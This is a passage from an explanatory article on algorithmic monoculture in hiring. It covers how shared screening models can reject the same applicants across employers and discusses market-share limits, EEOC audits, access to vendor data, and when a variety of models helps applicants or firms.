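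The figures come from past records, not from a live trial. Many of the applicants the models chose had never had an interview, so Li and colleagues estimated their chances from similar people who had. This would overstate the models' success if recruiters had rejected people for good reasons that the data don't show. The researchers could check this because the company assigned applicants to screeners at random. People who got past the strictest screeners did no better in interviews than those who got past lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters weren't rejecting people for such reasons. "Hired" means that the applicant satisfied this company's interviewers and accepted its offer. Data on later job performance covered only a small group.

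It is hard to get employers to pay for exploration, because an employer that interviews an applicant whose ability is uncertain bears the cost, while the vendor's other clients can use what the vendor learns. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that users would accept a model that gives them worse choices today to benefit others later, but they note that large platforms such as LinkedIn already experiment to some extent. A few users who ignore a model's advice or want different things may also provide enough exploration. For applicants, the most valuable result could be evidence of whether people whom models usually reject can do the work.

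### Market limits, monitoring and access to data

Employers can't see whether their competitors rejected the same people, so several proposals depend on regulators. Creel and Hellman suggested the most drastic one, which would make it illegal for one company or its algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. A regulator would need to know how many applicants each model scores in each sector to enforce this limit, and no such figures have been published.

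A limit on market share would reduce the damage from one vendor's outage or coding error. It would help less with mistakes that other vendors' models also make. A strict limit could also push employers toward less accurate products. One vendor can supply quite different models, as pymetrics did, so its market share may overstate how often its models reject the same people.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* proposes that the EEOC audit hiring outcomes by collecting data on who is rejected and how often the same people fail at different employers. If an audit found direct competitors using the same algorithm, the Federal Trade Commission could investigate whether this harmed competition. An audit might also find, for example, that rules against employment gaps were excluding people who had stopped work to raise children or recover from an illness. Employers could then let applicants explain a gap, which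 wouldn't require anyone to change vendors.

Such an audit needs records that identify the same person at different employers, along with each employer's overall rejection rate, so that auditors can calculate how many people would be rejected everywhere if the employers' decisions were independent. A sample of 200 people could be enough. If each faced four screens with pymetrics's average rejection rate, about six would fail all four by chance. At the rate Bommasani and colleagues observed, about 20 would, which is far more than chance could explain. The hard part is linking the records without exposing applicants' identities to employers. Auditors would also have to follow up some rejected applicants to learn whether the rejections were mistakes.

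The legal basis is uncertain as well, since the EEOC enforces discrimination law and repeated rejection may affect every group equally.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers make algorithmic hiring more transparent and create new ways for independent researchers to study it. Researchers who study one employer can't follow applicants elsewhere, those who use invented applicants can't observe the screening model, and those who audit a model before its release can't see what happens to real applicants. Vendor data can fill all three gaps, but pymetrics provided its data voluntarily. Vendors that expect bad results have little reason to share theirs, so research that relies on voluntary data may make the industry look better than it is.

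Vendors could also give employers the information about competition for each applicant that *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* calls for. A platform that manages its clients' interviews may already have this information, in which case sharing it would cost less than replacing the model. But it would only help applicants whom the shared model rates highly enough to be worth interviewing once the top-rated applicants are taken.

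### When does variety help?

Variety helps both rejected applicants and firms when a shared model would pass too few people to fill the available jobs, and the different models are similarly accurate, use different information and rarely overrate anyone by a wide margin. A second model can then identify good workers for jobs that would have stayed empty. In lending, it can identify reliable borrowers when lenders have money left to lend.

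If there are more than enough qualified applicants, the same variety mainly benefits firms. They hire better people, but just as many applicants end up without work, and fewer get their first choice of employer.

Changes that help applicants can also hurt firms. A lottery near the cutoff gives more people an interview but slightly lowers the quality of each employer's pool. Replacing a good shared model with several worse ones may also get more people interviews, but with a greater loss to employers. When firms use their predictions to set prices, customers benefit from models that make different errors, while the firms may earn less.

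Firms and applicants gain little from a variety of models if those models make the same errors, as two credit scores calculated from the same faulty file often do. In a market with only a few firms, abandoning a much more accurate shared model could leave both groups worse off, because firms would hire weaker people and good applicants would fail more screens.
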